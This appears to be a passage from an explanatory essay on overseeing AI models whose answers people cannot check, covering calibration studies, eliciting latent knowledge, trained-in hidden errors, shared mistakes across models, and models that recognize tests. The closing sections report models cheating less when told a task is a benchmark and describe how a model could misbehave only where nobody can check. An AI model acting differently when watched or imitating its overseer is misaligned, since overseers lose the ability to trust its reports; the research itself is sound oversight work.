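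The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences and the human majority on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right on 60.5% and people on 71.3%. Using human verdicts for those 280 and AI verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

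This approach can't catch confident mistakes. About 111 of the AI's roughly 236 errors were among the 280 sentences, so the other 125 or so, more than half, would never reach a person. If the AI is overconfident precisely where people would contradict it, a confidence cutoff hides those disagreements.

The kind of help people received also mattered. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who get an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it. Jain and colleagues found something close to this on the 280 sentences. When raters saw the AI's verdict, evidence and reasoning, they were more accurate than unassisted raters where the AI was right and less accurate where it was wrong. Search results and quotations without a verdict raised accuracy from 71% to 79% where the AI was right, and didn't lower it where the AI was wrong. With this help,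 the combined accuracy reached 91.3%.

In a later round, raters from the same pool had become more accurate through practice, and the evidence no longer improved their accuracy. Showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than they were with no help.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found no such gain across a broader set of tasks, which included spotting deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. They collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The majority of three unassisted people was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. The majority was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so someone who always knew which to trust would have scored 78.0%.

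Confidence was a poor guide to whether to trust the human or the model. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-model pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination by its test score, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the human and the model alone. Recalibration lowered the pooled ECE, but the ECE within individual datasets stayed at 0.14 to 0.18, so the same reported confidence still corresponded to different accuracy on different tasks. Jain and colleagues had a single task on which the model's confidence was fairly well calibrated, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

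Shi and colleagues also found a clear example of help that made oversight worse while barely changing average accuracy. When people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet with short rationales, their overall accuracy went from 62.5% to 61.7%, but their accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong fell from 37% to 21%. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to receive help, so differences between the groups could account for some of the fall.

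### What an oversight study should report

A study should record each participant's first answer and probability on every question. Comparing separate assisted and unassisted groups, as in Jain and colleagues' experiments, can show that help lowers accuracy where the model is wrong, but not which individuals abandoned a right answer. Asking for a first answer may make people defer less, so it is worth running one group without asking for it to measure that effect.

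The study should also report what participants would have scored by always deferring to the model, which is the accuracy of the answers the model itself favors on the same questions. If a consultant's side is assigned at random, this baseline should still use the answers the model favors, not the assigned ones, which are right 50% of the time. A tougher baseline, which follows from Recchia and colleagues' explanation, is to keep the participant's first answer when their confidence exceeds a fixed level and defer otherwise. People who beat both baselines have probably learned something from the exchange with the model.

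Experiments should report accuracy separately for the four combinations of right and wrong first answers and right and wrong model answers, with the number of questions in each. Wrong contradictions, where the overseer's first answer is right and the model's is wrong, are often scarce. The 100-question example has only eight, so a 75% resistance rate has a margin of error of about 30 points. Assigning the model's side at random would produce about 30 wrong contradictions per 100 questions with the same overseer. The analyst can then weight the results by how often each combination occurs when the model chooses its own side, provided that the model argues about as persuasively for assigned sides as for chosen ones.

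Calibration needs different groups because, as with models given a stated belief, splitting by the true answer would make even an ideal overseer look miscalibrated. The overseer knows whether the model agreed and whether they switched, so the study should compare confidence with accuracy in those groups. For the two overseers with 80 right answers each, the results would be:

| What the overseer did | Deferring overseer right | Selective overseer right |
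|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model from the start | 52 of 64 (81%) | 52 of 64 (81%) |
| Switched to the model's answer | 28 of 36 (78%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |
| Kept their own answer | None kept | 6 of 12 (50%) |

The selective overseer should be 92% sure after switching to the model's answer and 50% sure after overruling the model. An overseer who still felt 90% sure after overruling it would be 40 points overconfident on those questions.

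## Disagreements that nobody can yet settle

Measuring conditional calibration requires reference answers, which nobody can reliably supply once models outperform everyone who could check them. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. If the model is 90% sure that the code is safe and a programmer suspects that it isn't, nobody may be able to find out who is right. Being able to trust the 90% figure matters more to the programmer in this case than in one that an expert could quickly settle.

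Checked cases alone say little about unchecked ones. If nobody can settle a share u of the disagreements, and the model is right on a share s of the rest, then

$$(1-u)\,s \;\le\; P(\text{model right} \mid \text{disagreement}) \;\le\; (1-u)\,s + u$$

Suppose experts can settle 150 of the 250 disagreements in the 1,000-question example and find the model right on 99 of them, or 66%. Its accuracy over all 250 is between 40% and 80%, so 90% is too high. If they could settle only 50 and found the model right on 33, the range would be 13% to 93%, and 90% might be accurate. Collecting more questions of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range.

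### From checkable to uncheckable disagreements

To say more, an analyst has to assume that the model is right equally often on both kinds of question, given its confidence c and the overseer's belief h:

$$P(\text{right} \mid c, h, \text{uncheckable}) = P(\text{right} \mid c, h, \text{checkable})$$

The case for this rests on four premises:

1. The checked disagreements give an accurate estimate of how often the model is right.
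2. Whether anyone can settle a question is unrelated to whether the model is right about it.
3. The overseer's belief is equally good evidence on both kinds of question.
4. The model produces its answers and confidence in the same way on both.

Careful sampling and adjudication can secure the estimate itself. The others are harder to defend.

Whether a disagreement can be settled often depends on who is right. Suppose a model and a mathematician disagree about 200 conjectures, and the model is right on 120 of them. The model proves 90 of those 120, and the mathematician proves the model wrong on 20 of the other 80. The model is then right on 90 of the 110 settled conjectures (82%) but only 30 of the 90 unsettled ones (33%).

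As questions get harder, the overseer's belief also probably becomes weaker evidence, but so may the model's answer. In the 1,000-question example, a 90% accurate model was right in 66% of its disagreements with an 82% accurate overseer. Suppose the overseer's accuracy falls to 55% on uncheckable questions. If errors are independent, Bayes' formula implies that the model would be right in 82% of disagreements if its accuracy were 85%, in 66% if it were 70%, and in 55% if it were 60%. The measured 66% could therefore be too low, too high or coincidentally right for uncheckable questions.

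The hardest premise to test is that the model answers both kinds of question in the same way, because two very different ways of answering can look identical on every question people get right.

### Reporting the truth or predicting the overseer

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera would show after each possible plan and carries out plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the AI must represent the tampering somewhere internally. Its developers therefore use simple cases that people can label confidently to train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

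At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator converts the AI's internal picture of the situation into an answer. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the plan, and gives that answer instead. Suppose people label 1,000 training cases and get 30 wrong, while the AI's internal picture is right every time:

| Source of the training labels | Direct translator matches | Human simulator matches |
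|---|---|---|
| People's own judgments | 970 | 1,000 |
| Independently established answers | 1,000 | 970 |

The two reporters differ only on the 30 cases where people are wrong. If people's own labels are the target, the human simulator scores better on those cases because it reproduces people's mistakes.

A study that looked only at disagreements would also fail to detect a human simulator, which never contradicts the overseer. The simulator would make all its mistakes in cases where the two agree, by repeating the overseer's misplaced confidence. A fall in disagreements could therefore mean that the overseer is getting better or that the model is imitating the overseer.

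Christiano and colleagues considered whether better labels could rule out human simulators. A human operator could secretly exploit one of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software and then label the case. A reporter that simulated an observer who thought of only a few weaknesses would miss the exploit. But a reporter that simulated a more patient observer, who checked all 100, would match the label. That reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

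Giving the operator AI assistants would make it possible to settle harder cases, but Christiano and colleagues argue that training could still teach an AI things faster than people with such assistants could learn them. On this argument, a settled disagreement is evidence that the AI is not simulating the overseer, but the AI could still be simulating whoever settled the disagreement.

The worst-case argument shows that a bad reporter could fit all the data, but not that training would produce one. Christiano and colleagues say that it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce, and that direct translation may be the most natural way for a model to answer. They also consider changes to training that would favor the direct translator, but argue that these could also fail in the worst case.

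### Models with known errors

Researchers can study the problem by training models to make known mistakes. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes/no questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In the addition questions, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

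Mallen and colleagues then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, to predict the right answers in Alice's prompts, and tested them on Bob's prompts. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. On questions where Alice and Bob disagree, an AUROC of 1 means the probe follows the truth completely and 0 means it follows Bob. On those questions, the probes mostly kept following the truth even though the model's output followed Bob.

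In a harder test, probes trained on Alice's easiest questions were applied to Bob's hardest. The best method had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for probes trained on Bob's answers and 0.87 for probes trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. It recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores. These figures are harder to interpret because they include questions on which Alice and Bob agree. A probe that copied Bob perfectly would score 0 on the disagreements, so a score of 0.53 across all questions doesn't necessarily mean the probe was guessing.

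Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that learned what the model's internal state normally looks like on Alice's easy questions, without any examples of Bob's errors. Its best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95. A detector like this could warn an analyst that the model is answering uncheckable questions differently.

The setting was favorable in some respects. Bob's errors follow simple rules, and the largest model had 12 billion parameters. The researchers had also trained the models on Alice's correct answers, which nobody could do for questions beyond human knowledge. AUROC measures only ranking, so these results don't show that a probe's confidence would be calibrated in disagreements. Quirky models would also suit a test of calibration, because both the correct answers and Bob's answers are known.

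Later work has studied other kinds of hidden knowledge. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They recovered the word both by using only the model's outputs and by examining its internal state. The researchers knew the secret, so they could score the methods, but no overseer held a mistaken belief about it. *MechELK* (2026) comes closer to ordinary oversight because its tests combine quirky models with questions on which models trained on human text tend to repeat falsehoods.

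### Hidden expert answers and harder questions

Sandwiching experiments withhold the experts' answers until the end, so the overseer's disagreements with the model look unsettled to the overseer. If the model is right where non-experts are wrong, it isn't simply simulating non-experts. But it could still be simulating experts, whose writing is in its training data, and that wouldn't help on questions that experts get wrong.

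Testing a model on one set of questions and applying the result to harder ones raises a similar problem. In Mallen and colleagues' experiments, the "hard" questions were the hardest quarter of datasets that people could already label. An analyst could partly test the extrapolation by fitting a correction to the model's confidence on disagreements that a non-expert can settle, then checking it on disagreements that only experts can settle. If a 24-point gap on the first set became 35 points on the second, it would be unsafe to assume that the gap would stop growing on harder questions. A constant gap would be encouraging, but it would be evidence about only one step up in difficulty.

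In a post on the forum LessWrong, Ansh suggests looking for fields that are as hard as AI safety research but easier to check. Designing secure cryptography may be as hard, but people have made more progress on it and can judge the results better. Moving from one technical field to another might then be safer than moving from easy questions to hard ones. Ansh offers this as an intuition and thinks the step to harder questions will eventually be necessary anyway.

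### Waiting for an outcome or a proof

Outcomes can settle disagreements about forecasts that no expert could settle in advance. If a model and an economist disagree about next year's inflation, the official figure will show who was closer. But a study that has to wait a year for the outcome measures last year's model, which developers may have replaced. Acting on a forecast can also prevent the outcome that would have tested it, as when doctors treat a patient early.

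An outcome can also settle a question other than the one in dispute. In the vault example, every forecast of what the camera will show could be correct even after the diamond has been stolen. Scoring those forecasts would improve the AI's predictions of the video without testing whether its reporter reports the theft to people.

Machine-checked proofs avoid the delay for claims that someone can state formally, but a study that uses them should report how many claims remained open. In the example with 200 conjectures, the 82% accuracy on settled claims is much less impressive given that 45% of the conjectures were still unsettled.

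### Agreement among several models

When no reference answer exists, asking more models can help, but their agreement is weaker evidence if the models tend to make the same errors. Suppose a model is right in 66% of the cases where it contradicts an overseer, which is odds of about 1.9 to 1. Three other models, each 80% accurate on these questions and with independent errors, all agree with it. Each agreement multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4, so together they multiply the odds by 64 and raise the probability that the model is right to 99%. But if all three would agree with the model in 60% of cases where it is right and 40% of cases where it is wrong, the odds rise only by a factor of 1.5, and the probability is 74%.

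Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models share mistakes with

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where c_obs is how often two models give the same answer and c_exp is how often they would if their errors were independent. (The full version also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each answer.) Two independent models with 80% accuracy on four-choice questions would agree on 65% of them. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is 0.42.

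Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. They also found that AI judges favored models similar to themselves. Without an answer key, Qwen2.5-72B marked as right 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of answers from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama was right 51% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 41%. The similarity figures come from multiple-choice tests of models that are now old, and Goel and colleagues didn't establish why more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

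Newer models also share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* describes two models from different companies, with no publicly stated link, that gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

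Mallen and colleagues point out that a method for reading a model's internal knowledge could help even if it were no more accurate than the model's output or human judgment, because it might make different mistakes.

### How supervising a superhuman model would differ

Weak-to-strong training has reference answers because researchers choose tasks that people can already check. Burns and colleagues list several ways in which their experiments differ from humans supervising superhuman models:

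- **Ease of imitation:** The students may not have learned the features needed to imitate a small model, while future models will probably represent human behavior in detail and so find copying easier.
- **Types of error:** A small model's mistakes may differ from those people make when they supervise something more capable than themselves.
- **Knowledge in the training data:** The students had already read text by people who could do the tasks. No human text would contain superhuman knowledge, so it might be harder to draw out.
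- **Learning tendencies:** Developers may build superhuman models in new ways, and those models may generalize differently.

Easy imitation and the lack of relevant human text would both make the real problem harder than the experiments suggest. Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against correct answers many times while refining them, though they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks. Future developers couldn't refine a method this way on questions that nobody can answer.

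In Goel and colleagues' version of the experiment, the overseers had trained on correct answers and started out about 4 percentage points more accurate than the students. Some of the students' improvement came from learning what the overseers knew, whereas a human supervising a superhuman model may have much less to teach it.

### When a model recognizes a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently outside the test. In one pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of episodes whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

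peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result tentative, and it concerns one task and cheating rather than confidence. If reported confidence changed in a similar way, a gap measured in a test would be a poor guide to the gap in use.

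Making tests more realistic would solve only part of this problem. Ansh warns that a model working against its developers could behave badly only in fields that people can't check. It would only have to judge whether anyone could find out the answer, which it could do without recognizing a test. Testers could make that judgment harder by using questions that look impossible to check but whose answers they know, such as whether a colleague has planted a flaw in a large body of code.
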